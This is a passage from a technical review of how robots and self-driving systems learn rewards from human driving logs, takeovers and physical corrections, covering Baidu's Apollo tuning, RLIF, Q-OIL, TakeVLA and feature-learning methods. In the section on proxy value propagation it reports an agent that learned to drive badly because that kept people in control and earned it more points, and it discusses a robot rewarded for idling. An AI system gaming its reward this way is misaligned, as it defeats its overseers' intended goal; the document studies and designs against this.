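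Suppose the driver had always taken the steady option, and it really was the best one. It beats the fast option if the penalty on discomfort is at least 0.5 times the weight on progress, and it beats the slow option if the penalty is at most 4 times that weight. Any ratio between 0.5 and 4 is therefore consistent with the recordings, and more recordings of the same choice would not narrow the range. Adding an option with progress of 0.9 and discomfort of 0.4 would narrow it. Choosing the new option would imply a ratio below 1, and staying with the steady option would imply a ratio above 1. Likewise, if two features rise and fall together in every recording, fitting separate weights to them requires new recordings in which they don't.

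Potential-based shaping produces an ambiguity that survives even this. It gives each state a number, its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

γ × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

where γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes which policy is best. For example, a delivery van can reach a customer by a main road, whose two stages cost 4 and 3 points, or by side streets, whose stages cost 6 and 2. The totals are −7 and −8. Now give the halfway point on the main road a potential of 5, the halfway point on the side streets a potential of 2, and the depot and the customer a potential of 0. With γ = 1, the main road's stages score +1 and −8, and those of the side streets score −4 and −4. The totals are still −7 and −8, because whatever the van gains on reaching a halfway point it loses on leaving.

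Recordings of complete trips cannot distinguish the two rewards, and the exponential model predicts the same choices under both. An engineer who saw only the second reward might conclude that drivers enjoy the first stage of the main road. The difference affects behaviour if the company later lets vans finish their shift at the halfway point. Under the original reward, driving there for no reason scores −4 and staying at the depot scores 0. If the engineers reuse the shaped stage scores unchanged, the same trip scores +1.

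Recordings from days when drivers could stop halfway would distinguish these rewards. More generally, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that watching people pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can, under certain conditions, determine it up to an added constant. Few driving logs come close to those conditions, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents inverse reinforcement learning as inherently ill-posed. More varied recordings also cannot supply a feature that the designers left out, or show that people approve of their own habits. If most drivers in the recordings speed, the fitted reward will give the speed limit little weight.

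### Baidu's Apollo system

*An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas on a large scale at the Chinese technology company Baidu. Its self-driving platform, Apollo, chose trajectories by their reward, which experts had been adjusting by hand. Judging one set of weights took thousands of driving scenarios, and adjusting some weights for a new kind of road could mean retuning the rest. The new system fitted the reward offline from recordings of expert drivers, so nobody had to test half-trained weights in traffic.

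The standard methods have to find the best policy for each new set of reward weights before they can improve the weights. Fan and colleagues avoided this by generating random trajectories for each recorded scene and training the reward function to score the human's trajectory above them. They assumed only that the human's trajectory was near the top on average. In training, a comparison between the human's trajectory and a random one counts 20 times as much when the random one scores higher.

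They also made every comparison within a single scene. Suppose people keep a 30-metre gap on a motorway, where random trajectories average 20, and an 8-metre gap in town, where random ones average 5. The human gap is longer than the random one in both places. But if all the trajectories are pooled, the random ones from the motorway have longer gaps than the human ones from town, and the gap looks less important than it is. Fan and colleagues call this background shifting.

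The reward was a small neural network. At each of 18 moments, it took 21 measurements, including speed, jerk, distance to the nearest obstacle and distance to a stop line, and passed them through a layer of 15 units. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. The same network scored the human and random trajectories. How much each moment counted was also learned in training, rather than set by a fixed discount factor.

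The recordings came from more than 1,000 hours of expert driving. After the team removed frames with no obstacles or changes of speed, 718 million remained, and it generated about four random trajectories to compare with each, 2.8 billion in all. If the total was close to 1,000 hours, that is about 200 frames for every second of driving. Neighbouring frames must have been almost identical, so the frame count is a poor measure of how varied the situations were.

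Fan and colleagues tested the reward by using it to choose a speed along a path that another part of the planner had fixed. They compared it with a classifier, modelled on generative adversarial networks, that learned to label trajectories as human or random without comparing them scene by scene. The simulation had more than 3,400 cases of about two minutes each, including turns, lane changes and overtaking.

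| Within the set limits | Scene-by-scene ranking | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 100% | 100% |
| Speed | 100% | 99.49% |
| Acceleration along the road | 99.33% | 86.80% |
| Sideways acceleration | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Jerk along the road | 97.77% | 71.20% |
| Sideways jerk | 82.77% | 82.57% |

The large differences are all in motion along the road, as expected, since the reward controlled only speed. Both methods avoided every collision, so the cases were too easy to reveal any difference in safety. The results support comparing trajectories within a scene. They do not show that learning beats hand-tuning, which the project aimed to replace, because the table includes no hand-tuned reward.

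Fan and colleagues also used the tuned reward for more than 25,000 miles of road driving between April 2 and July 25, 2018. They describe its performance as good, but report no rate of takeovers or faults and no figures for the reward it replaced.

### Learned rewards against hand-tuned ones

Rosbach and colleagues did make that comparison, on a prototype Volkswagen. Their planner generated about 4,000 candidate trajectories each time it planned and scored them with a weighted sum of 12 features. An expert set the weights by hand, and maximum-entropy training then adjusted them to match a human driver. On separate test stretches, this training brought the car's chosen trajectory 22% closer to the human's on straight roads but only 4% closer on curves. Training from random weights reduced the distance by 73% on straight roads and 43% on curves, but the trajectories chosen with random weights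 were much farther from the human's to begin with.

The test gave the learned rewards two advantages. Training produced separate rewards for straight and curved roads, whereas the expert had tuned one reward for driving in general. Training also aimed to match the human, while the expert may have been willing to depart from the human for a smoother ride. The researchers switched off object recognition and used only static scenes, so the result does not cover other traffic.

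*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) included traffic and used recordings from Waymo, a self-driving car company. It changed only the weights on seven features and kept the rest of the planner the same. In 2,246 city scenes, the planner chose trajectories closer to the recorded ones with learned weights than with manually tuned weights. Learning the weights with maximum entropy worked marginally better than with maximum margin.

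A neural network that scored the candidates directly did no better than the weighted sum. The best of its three highest-scoring trajectories ended an average of 2.91 metres from the recorded position, against 2.78 metres for the weighted sum. Although a neural network far outperformed a weighted sum in Wang and Fitzgerald's study of robot-arm corrections, the more flexible reward is not always worth the loss of readable weights. However, the planner never controlled the car in this test. Each scene started from a recorded position, so one bad choice could not lead to a worse situation.

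The choice of features can matter more than the fitting method. Xu and colleagues recorded 270 lane changes and 143 stretches of car-following on Beijing's Fourth Ring Road. With the usual features for comfort, efficiency and safety, their planner made the same choice as the driver (change left, change right or stay) in 69.93% of test cases. Adding a learned measure of the driver's incentive to change lanes raised this to 86.01%. When they trained a version on data that was mostly car-following, it matched the driver more often overall but missed many more lane changes. Long recordings of ordinary driving are also mostly car-following, and the situations that most need a good reward are usually rare.

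Motional, another self-driving car company, tested learned rewards on public roads. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) trained DriveIRL, a network that scores candidate trajectories, on about 556 hours of driving in Las Vegas. The candidates did not include the human's exact trajectory, so the team trained the network to imitate the nearest one, which was sometimes unsafe. When they left unsafe candidates in, the average collision score in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.036. They compared the network with a standard car-following formula but not with a hand-tuned reward.

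*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that comparison. TreeIRL first searches possible sequences of acceleration and braking, using a reward with hand-set weights, and keeps up to 100 promising trajectories. A network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving then picks the most human-like one. The team tested four planners in a car in Las Vegas and counted how often the safety driver took over because the car seemed unsafe.

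| Planner | What chose the trajectory | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | Learned score | 64.3 | 1.43 |
| DriveIRL with a safety filter | Learned score, after a rule removed unsafe candidates | 87.9 | 6.76 |
| Search alone | Hand-set reward | 115.8 | 7.68 |
| TreeIRL | Hand-set reward, then learned score | 268.4 | 17.89 |

TreeIRL and the search alone each had about 15 safety takeovers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. When the team replayed the takeovers in simulation, many would not have ended in a collision, so the figures partly measure how safe the car felt. DriveIRL also generated candidates more crudely, which explains some of its poor result. Still, these are the most useful road data here, and they support using a learned score to refine a hand-set reward over using either alone.

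### Driving rewards in 2026

Newer systems often take their rewards from sources other than human driving logs. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes a widely used formula that combines collision avoidance, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. Some learned rewards are trained to predict the scores from such formulas. IRL-VLA, a system in the survey, is named after inverse reinforcement learning but learns its reward from labels produced by an extended version of the formula. DriveCritic, also in the survey, learns from people's preferences between pairs of trajectories.

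*DriveReward* (2026) trains a vision-language model to score driving. Reinforcement learning using the model's predictions of the formula's score raised a policy from 40.2 to 51.4 on Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test, even though the reward model had learned from a different dataset. This result compares the policy only with itself before reinforcement learning, so it does not show that the learned reward is better than the formula. A model that accurately predicts a formula's score will also reproduce the formula's omissions, such as the wet floor that the hospital robot's designers forgot.

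Researchers still infer cost functions from people's driving, but on a smaller scale. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes a 2023 planner that infers a personal cost function online. This is closer to revision during operation than Baidu's offline tuning was.

*DriveZero* (2026) makes a more basic objection to logs. Each recorded scene contains only one outcome, even when several actions would have been reasonable, and dangerous deviations and recoveries are rare. Its planner learns from a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, which drives better than the humans in the recordings used to set up the simulated scenes. Training that policy still requires a reward function, so someone still has to decide what to score. The paper also points out that logs of human driving lack the situations that a learned policy gets itself into. Recordings of takeovers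 do include such situations, since each takeover starts in one.

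## What can a system learn from the moment a person takes over?

A system can learn from both when a person takes over and what the person does next. The timing suggests that the system was doing badly or was about to, and the person's actions suggest a better way to act.

The timing of a takeover can be good evidence that something has gone wrong, even when the person's actions are a poor example to copy. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment instead of staying out of trouble.

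### Timing as a reward

RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) turns the start of a takeover into a reward. A person watches the robot work and can take over for a few steps before handing back control. The robot's last action before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and all other steps get 0. RLIF stores all of these steps and trains the policy to increase the total reward, using an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that the current policy would not have chosen. The robot then goes back to work with the new policy, still under supervision.

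Suppose the hospital delivery robot makes a decision every half second, the discount factor is 0.9, and an operator takes over just before a wet patch. The robot's last action is worth −1, the one before it −0.9, and driving fast two seconds before the last action −0.66. If slowing down then would have prevented the takeover, it is worth 0, so the robot learns to slow down, provided its sensors can detect water. Parking in a corner also scores 0, the highest possible score, unless people take over when the robot is idle.

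The theory depends on when people take over. Luo and colleagues assume that the person compares the robot's action with their own. If their own is better by more than a margin δ, they take over with a high probability, such as 95%, and otherwise with a low one, such as 5%. The person's judgement can be much better than their steering. Under these assumptions, a policy that is optimal for the takeover reward falls short of the best possible policy by no more than

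V(best) − max(V(judge), V(person)) + δ × ε / (1 − γ)

Here V is the true reward that a policy earns, "person" is the policy the person steers by, and "judge" is the policy they judge by. ε measures how often the learned policy's choices differ from theirs, and γ is the discount factor. The corresponding limit for DAgger, a family of methods that copy the person's actions, has V(person) in place of the maximum, so RLIF has the better guarantee when people judge better than they steer.

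The theorem does not guarantee that a robot will outperform its supervisor, because it also assumes that the person would not interrupt a robot that steers exactly as they do. Such a robot earns the highest takeover reward, so the limit must also hold for it. The last term must therefore be at least as large as the gap between V(judge) and V(person).

It often did in simulations, where programs of varying skill played the person. A score of 100 matches the performance of a reference expert. The copying method in the table is HG-DAgger, which trains only on what people do during takeovers.

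| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, takeovers based on value | RLIF, takeovers at random | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
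| One-legged hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF needed well-timed takeovers when the supervisor was weak. In the value-based version, a separate value function decided when to take over, so the timing could reflect how good the robot's walking was, even if the supervisor could barely walk. When the researchers made that value function less accurate, the robot learned less. Much of the information about the task therefore came from the value function, which was unusually accurate.

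Luo and colleagues also tried the method with a real arm and a human operator. The arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and succeeded every time. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, with 95% success.

### Learning from the decision not to take over

An hour without a takeover counts more in the robot's favour when taking over is easy. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models a person as taking over when their own action is better than the one they expect from the robot, by enough to justify the effort. The model adds random noise to this decision, so the threshold is not exact.

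Suppose the hospital's operator counts taking over as a loss of 2 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. As before, the slow crossing is worth 24 points, and the fast one is worth 30 points minus the wet-floor penalty for two seconds. If the penalty is 5 points per second, the slow crossing is better by 4 points, and the probability of a takeover is about 98%. If it is 3 points per second, the crossings are worth the same, and the probability of a takeover is about 2%. A takeover is therefore about 43 times as likely under the larger penalty, and an uninterrupted fast crossing is about 43 times as likely under the smaller one.

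MILE never calculates such a penalty. It assumes that people choose actions by the exponential formula, so the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. MILE can therefore use the policy's own action probabilities in place of the unknown values. It trains the policy to predict both when people take over and what they do, and it trains a second network to represent what people expect of the robot.

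A real robot arm using MILE learned to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole 80% of the time after four rounds of three attempts each. Methods that copied people's actions improved little. In a study with ten people, MILE's model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network trained to classify them. But it uses only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may watch a problem develop before they act.

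### Ranking the person's action above the robot's

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use both the timing and the actions. Their method works with values, which estimate the total future reward after an action, but it has no reward. At each step of a takeover, it trains a network to give the person's action a value of +1 and the action the robot wanted to take a value of −1. For every recorded step, it also trains the network to make

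value of this action = γ × value of the best next action

This carries the labels back to earlier states. If γ is 0.9, an action that leads to a state where the person's choice is worth +1 should be worth 0.9. The policy then picks the actions with the highest values.

Using +1 and −1 as rewards creates a problem, because a reward belongs to a step that happened and nobody carried out the overruled action. Nobody knows what state that action would have led to, so the algorithm cannot calculate its long-term value. In an early experiment, the researchers therefore rewarded only the steps that people controlled. The agent learned to drive badly, because bad driving kept people in control and earned it more points.

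With fixed values instead, an agent in a driving simulator reached its destination in 86% of unfamiliar scenes after 40,000 steps, with people in control for 14,600 of them. HG-DAgger reached 4.5%, and a copying method that gives takeovers extra weight reached 46.5%. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with the designers' reward reached 70% after a million steps. Without the rule that carries values back to earlier states, the new method's success rate fell to 22%. Adding the designers' reward to the new method did not help (75.5%). The researchers repeated some of these experiments less often than others because human time was scarce.

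The method has since worked on physical robots. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) added a term for copying people's actions and trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot, each within 15 minutes and without a reward. The tasks were to follow a person and to move forward without hitting anything, including people who suddenly stepped in front of the robot.

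A person who takes over early keeps the robot out of the dangerous states it was heading for, so the data contain no example of what to do there. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) fills this gap with predicted states. The system shows the person where the robot will be over the next second if it repeats its current action. If the person takes over, the method records that the person's action was better than the robot's in the current state and in the first few predicted states. Training then makes the person's action more probable than the robot's in all of these states, and also teaches the robot to copy what the person did in the states that really occurred.

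The method depends on an estimate of how far ahead the person's action would still be right. Suppose an operator brakes 60 cm before a three-metre wet patch, with the robot moving at 1.5 m/s and the predictions 0.1 seconds apart. Four predicted states reach the edge of the water, but thirty extend 90 cm past the far side, where braking would be a mistake. Looking further ahead covers more of the states the robot would visit but makes the preferences less accurate. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on the policy's shortfall that reflects this trade-off. In their driving simulator, four steps worked best.

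After 10,000 training steps with real people supervising, the method reached its destination in 76% of test scenes, compared with 46% for proxy value propagation. People controlled 2,900 steps with the method and 4,900 with proxy value propagation. When a program replaced the human supervisor, copying alone reached the destination in 42% of scenes and the full method in 81%, so the predicted preferences accounted for much of the gain. All the experiments were simulations, and the method assumes that the person's corrections are right.

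### Takeovers in self-driving cars

Self-driving car companies routinely record takeovers but rarely publish the data, so two recent projects generate their own in Bench2Drive, the simulated driving test. In both, the "expert" that takes over is PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the true positions of cars and pedestrians from the simulator. PDM-Lite scores 96.25 on the test and takes over by fixed rules, without human fatigue, so the results show what can be learned from skilled, consistent takeovers.

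In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) let the program take over for two seconds when it predicted a collision or when its steering differed sharply from the car's. They considered it inherently difficult to fit an explicit reward to such data, so they treated each takeover as a preference for the program's action over the car's most probable action. In each round, the car first learned to copy the program and then trained on the preferences.

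Over several rounds, the driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for breaking rules, rose from 61.82 to 71.39. The share of routes completed on time without a violation rose from 25.35% to 40.83%. In a comparison of training methods, copying alone raised the driving score to 63.64, preferences alone to 63.44, and both together to 65.85. Copying makes good actions more likely but does little to suppress bad ones, and preferences help little if the car rarely considers the right action. Liu and colleagues did not test an explicit reward, so their results do not show whether preferences would work better.

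Their method also makes no use of what happened just before the takeover, when there was still time to avoid the problem. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TakeVLA, a system that does use this period. It builds on a model that, before it drives, writes a short sentence about what it should do. The reason for a takeover is known, but no record exists of what the program would have done in the second before it. The researchers therefore train the model to write a suitable warning for that second, such as to stop now to avoid a collision, and rely on the link between its sentences and its driving to make it slow down.

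TakeVLA then practises on reconstructions of the takeover scenes. At each moment of a two-second simulation, the car loses points equal to its distance from the program's path, and another 30 if it hits something. The model tries eight responses to each scene and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Other road users repeat their recorded movements, so they do not react to anything new the car does.

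After three rounds, the driving score had risen by 4.93 points, from 84.79 to 89.72. The researchers measured the contribution of each part over a single round:

| Training | Driving score | Routes completed without a violation | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| + copying during takeovers | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| + more urgent sentences | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
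| + warnings in the second before | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| + practice with the reward | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

Copying provided almost half of the gain in driving score and nearly all of the gain in completed routes. The warnings mainly gave the car more time to react. The reward added about half a point, which may be partly chance. It also needed both of its terms. When the researchers rewarded only closeness to the program's path, the average time to collision fell to 7.54 seconds, lower than before any practice with the reward.

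### What people do when they take over

Human supervisors are much less consistent than PDM-Lite. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. For each task, the researchers trained a strong reference policy and used its value estimates to judge every action by the person and the robot.

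People tended to take over after the robot had stalled or slipped back for a while. This answers the worry that RLIF would reward a robot for parking in a corner, at least when supervisors are trying to get a task done. Compared with the best action available, the robot's actions were about equally good whether or not somebody took over, so the last action before a takeover, which RLIF punishes, is often no worse than the actions before it.

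Even a robot's recent progress predicts takeovers poorly. In data held back for testing, a rule based on progress identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45% for a rule based on the robot's current action. But only 17.5% of the moments the progress rule flagged were real interventions.

The quality of the corrections was also mixed. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Proxy value propagation always ranks the person's action higher, which would have been unjustified in the other 30% to 48%. Actions during takeovers led to routes that averaged 3.16 times the length of the best route to the goal, compared with 1.91 times for full demonstrations by people. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in.

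These figures may make people look worse than they are. The participants used a simplified control device and could not see what the robot was planning. Someone who wanted to grasp an object from the left may have lost points because the reference policy had learned to grasp it from the right. Still, a robot that copies such a person will mix two incompatible plans, even if either plan would have worked on its own.

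### Learning from takeovers on real robots

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed Q-OIL to learn from imperfect corrections. The robot earns a reward for completing the task, plus a small bonus for each step a person controls. The bonus encourages the robot to try what people did, but it can abandon their actions if something else works better. As takeovers become rare, the bonus has less influence.

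A bonus for human control could recreate the problem of the agent that drove badly to keep people in charge. If the value of a takeover spread back to earlier steps, the robot would learn to value the failures that led to the takeover. Q-OIL therefore keeps two value estimates. The first uses only the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but takes all future value from the first, so the bonus cannot spread to earlier steps. When the researchers removed this separation, larger bonuses made the robot perform worse.

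In tests with four people and two simulated tasks, Q-OIL outperformed every alternative, and RLIF failed to learn within the limit of 8,000 or 12,000 steps. RLIF did much worse than in its original experiments, though the limit was low for a method that learns from so little information. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, after 17 takeovers in training. The same learning method without the bonus never completed the task, even after 36 takeovers. In a pouring task, the success rates were 70% with the bonus and 30% without it, but each rate came from only ten attempts.

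Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trusts corrections more in RECAP, the method it used in 2025 to train its model π*0.6. A network predicts how much longer a task will take, and RECAP labels each of the robot's actions as good or bad according to whether it improved on that prediction, but it labels human corrections as good without checking them. The company reported that RECAP more than doubled the robot's output on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. Skilled operators may well deserve that trust, although the Q-OIL participants were also experienced.

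Another approach is to automate most takeovers. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a second system to choose between the robot's policy, a controller that steers back towards a successful demonstration, and a program written for the task. This second system regularly lets the policy work alone to test how much help the policy still needs. Across five tasks on a real robot arm, the trained policies succeeded 89.67% of the time, with people in control for 0.77% of the training steps. HIL-SERL, a leading method in which people make the corrections, reached 83.67% with people in control for 54.03% of the steps.

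People and automatic controllers together were in charge for about 56% of training, so the robot did not need less help. Engineers had moved the work of helping it into the task program, and when the researchers removed that program on two tasks, success fell to zero. Automatic takeovers also provide no new information about what people want. A controller can regrasp a dropped ring because somebody has already specified that the ring should reach its destination.

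### Fit a reward or change the policy?

Most of these methods change the policy without fitting a reward, which makes sense because a single takeover is consistent with many rewards. A preference between two actions can improve a policy without identifying the right reward. Direct methods are also fast; Cai and colleagues needed 12 minutes of supervised driving. But a method that copies or ranks actions also learns people's mistakes, and Q-OIL did better by using a task reward to override those mistakes.

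That only works if the task reward is right. In the Q-OIL experiments, success was easy to define, so a correction that slowed the robot down was a poor one. At the hospital, the operator's slow crossing of the wet floor would also look poor, because the robot's reward counts speed and collisions but not water. The robot would try the slow crossing while the bonus lasted and then return to driving fast. Takeovers should therefore guide the robot's search if it has the right goal but is bad at reaching it, but they have to change or override the reward if the goal is wrong.

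The explicit rewards in this work do not fully meet that need. RLIF's reward depends on whether a supervisor stepped in, and TakeVLA's on the distance from one recorded path in one scene. Neither includes a general term, such as a penalty for speed on wet floors. OopsieRecover, the robot-arm method that infers a cost from takeovers, comes closer.

Changing the policy directly is the better-supported choice for a quick repair in a familiar setting. Fitting a reward is worth the extra work when the repair has to keep working after the policy is replaced. The values a robot learns from takeovers depend on how that robot moves, so a heavier robot with weaker brakes would need new values. A penalty for driving fast on wet floors would still apply, and the heavier robot could use it to work out that it has to brake sooner.

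## What happens when the system misreads why a person intervened?

Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee, and someone drags it away from a laptop, which also moves it away from the edge of the table. If the arm's reward has a feature for distance from the edge but none for distance from the laptop, the update can only attribute the correction to the edge. If the drag raises that feature from 0.2 to 0.6 and the learning rate is 1, the feature's weight goes from 0 to 0.4. The arm then stays clear of the laptop until someone moves the laptop to the middle of the table. Because the arm's reward is now higher in the middle, it carries the coffee straight over the laptop.

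Updating one weight at a time does not help, because the edge is the known feature that changed most. More drags of the same kind would raise the wrong weight further. A system with all the right features can make a similar mistake if its model of the person is wrong. For example, a person guiding the arm may tilt a cup because they cannot hold it level, and the system may conclude that they wanted it tilted.

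### When no weights explain the push

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) checks whether any setting of the weights makes a person's behaviour look sensible. It uses the exponential choice model but estimates β, the measure of how reliably people pick the better option, along with the weights. If the behaviour would be a poor choice under every reward the robot can represent, the most probable β is low. At β = 0, the model predicts random choices whatever the person wants, so the behaviour carries no information and the robot's estimate of the weights does not change.

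The full calculation is too slow for live pushes, so the arm instead finds the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and calculates

β = k / (2λ × (|actual push|² − |smallest push|²))

where k is the number of directions in which the person can push and λ is the penalty on effort. Take an arm that moves in a flat plane and measures only its height, with k = 2 and λ = 1. Someone who wants it lower pushes down with 3 units of force and accidentally sideways with 0.5. The smallest push with the same effect is 3 units down, so the squares are 9.25 and 9, and β is 4. Someone steering the mug around a laptop pushes sideways with 4 units and down with 3. The squares are now 25 and 9, and β is about 0.06, because most of the effort changed nothing that the arm measures.

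The researchers had earlier told people what to correct and recorded their pushes. The arm uses these recordings and the new push to estimate the probability q that the push was about a feature in its reward function. It then multiplies the usual change in the weights by q, so the weights change by the full amount when q = 1 and stay the same when q = 0.

Twelve people tested the method on a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. The reward included the feature they had to correct in two tasks and lacked it in two others. When the feature was missing, estimating β gave significantly lower regret than using a fixed value. When the feature was present, regret did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning when β was estimated. The method limits the damage from a missing feature but does not add the feature, so an arm that ignores corrections about the laptop will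 keep carrying coffee over it.

It would also miss the error in the opening example. Dragging the arm straight away from the laptop is an efficient way to move it away from the table edge, so β would be high. Bobu and colleagues found the same problem in demonstrations. They asked twelve people to keep a cup away from their own bodies, a distance that the robot's reward did not include. Some of the trajectories happened to stay clear of a laptop, which the reward did include. From one of these, the method inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Its confidence was low for other people's trajectories, which did not avoid the laptop. Pooling all twelve lowered the confidence, but the laptop was still slightly more likely than the other explanations.

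Detecting the misreading therefore requires corrections in which one feature changes without the other. A more flexible reward function requires even more varied corrections, because it can fit almost any single push.

### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for feature traces when β is low. These are short movements from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach "too close to the laptop", the person puts the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

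A neural network learns to give each state a value between 0 and 1. For every pair of states on a trace, training pushes the earlier state's value above the later one's, with some allowance for slips. It also moves the values of all the traces' starting points towards one shared value and those of their end points towards another. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, provides 741 comparisons, so ten traces are enough to train a small network. The robot then adds the new feature to its reward with a weight of zero and updates that weight using the push it could not explain.

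When an expert provided the traces on a real arm, the resulting rewards were closer to the true ones than those a neural network learned from whole demonstrations, in all three tasks and for every amount of data. Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to random ones. Rewards built on these features still beat those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical arm, though an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights.

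The researchers told these participants which feature to teach and showed them what it looked like, but someone who has just pushed a robot arm in irritation may have only a vague idea of what was wrong. Bobu and colleagues also doubt that people could teach a feature as abstract as comfort. The network struggled to learn from positions and orientations together, because irrelevant measurements happened to vary with the relevant ones. The researchers therefore trained it on one or the other, so someone had to decide beforehand which kind of measurement mattered.

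A later extension, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), has people teach each feature separately before they give any demonstrations. The system then doesn't have to rely on a low β to detect that a feature is missing, but people have to know in advance which features they will care about.

### Moving the objects instead of the robot

Traces can be ambiguous in the same way as pushes. If a cup stands next to the laptop, every movement away from the laptop is also a movement away from the cup. Ngui and colleagues address this with FERRET, released in October 2026. The robot replays a fixed movement while the person edits a virtual scene, for instance by sliding the laptop away until the movement is acceptable. The arm's path length, posture and distance from the table edge stay the same, so none of them can explain the edit.

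One test of this idea used a scene where the laptop mattered and the cup beside it did not. From traces of the robot's movement, every model learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood, and none found the right feature. From scene edits, the Relational model recovered something close to the true feature. It takes each object's position relative to the robot's hand, so sliding a laptop to the left gives it the same input as moving the hand to the right. Two models that had to learn such relations penalized too wide an area, and the original feature-learning network could not link the penalty to the laptop.

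The result shows that scene edits can contain information that robot movements lack. However, the researchers generated all the traces themselves and ran no user study, so nobody knows whether ordinary users would make such clean edits. They also labelled each object's type and attributes by hand, so the successful model only had to learn which of the listed objects mattered. Edits can also be ambiguous, since sliding the laptop away from the arm may also move it away from the cup. The Relational model avoids this ambiguity only because it never compares objects with each other, so it would be a poor choice for someone who did want the cup kept away from the laptop.

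### Features that people forgot to show

Even a feature that is in the reward can get the wrong weight if people paid no attention to it. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at varying distances, and the usual fitting methods treat that variation as a sign that the person doesn't care about the distance. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) instead uses the variation to decide what the robot should ask about. The method compares how much each feature varies between demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where the demonstrator does or does not care about it. The robot then names the doubtful feature and requests more demonstrations. It sets that feature's weight mainly from the new demonstrations and the other weights mainly from the old ones.

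In a study with twelve people and a real robot arm, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on average, on a scale with a range of 1, when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot just asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. Without the weighting, the demonstrations people gave after hearing the feature's name also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Knowing what people had attended to therefore mattered at least as much as getting different movements from them. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so only the simulations tested whether it could find the gap.

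*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses detected gaps to choose which trajectories people should compare. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to infer from an instruction which measurements the reward should ignore. Like the method of Merker and colleagues, *Asking Smarter Questions* starts from a list of candidate features and cannot generate questions about features missing from that list. A test based on variation can also miss a feature that stayed constant because the laptop was always in the same corner.

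### People who teach and people who simply act

People who know that a robot is learning may exaggerate to make a point. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot that must learn whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, someone who only wants to reach the other side is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

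Suppose the robot starts out 50% sure that grass is forbidden and sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is simply acting, that probability rises to 67%. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability rises to 100%, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. When grass is in fact allowed and the person just happened to take the pavement, both assumptions move the robot towards a false belief, but only the teaching assumption makes it certain.

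Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry is general. A literal robot assumes that people simply act, rather than act to teach it. By their definition, teachers do at least as well with a literal robot as people who simply act. The literal robot has the right model of people who simply act, so with them it does at least as well as a robot that expects a teacher. Therefore, a robot that takes a teacher literally never does worse than one that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching.

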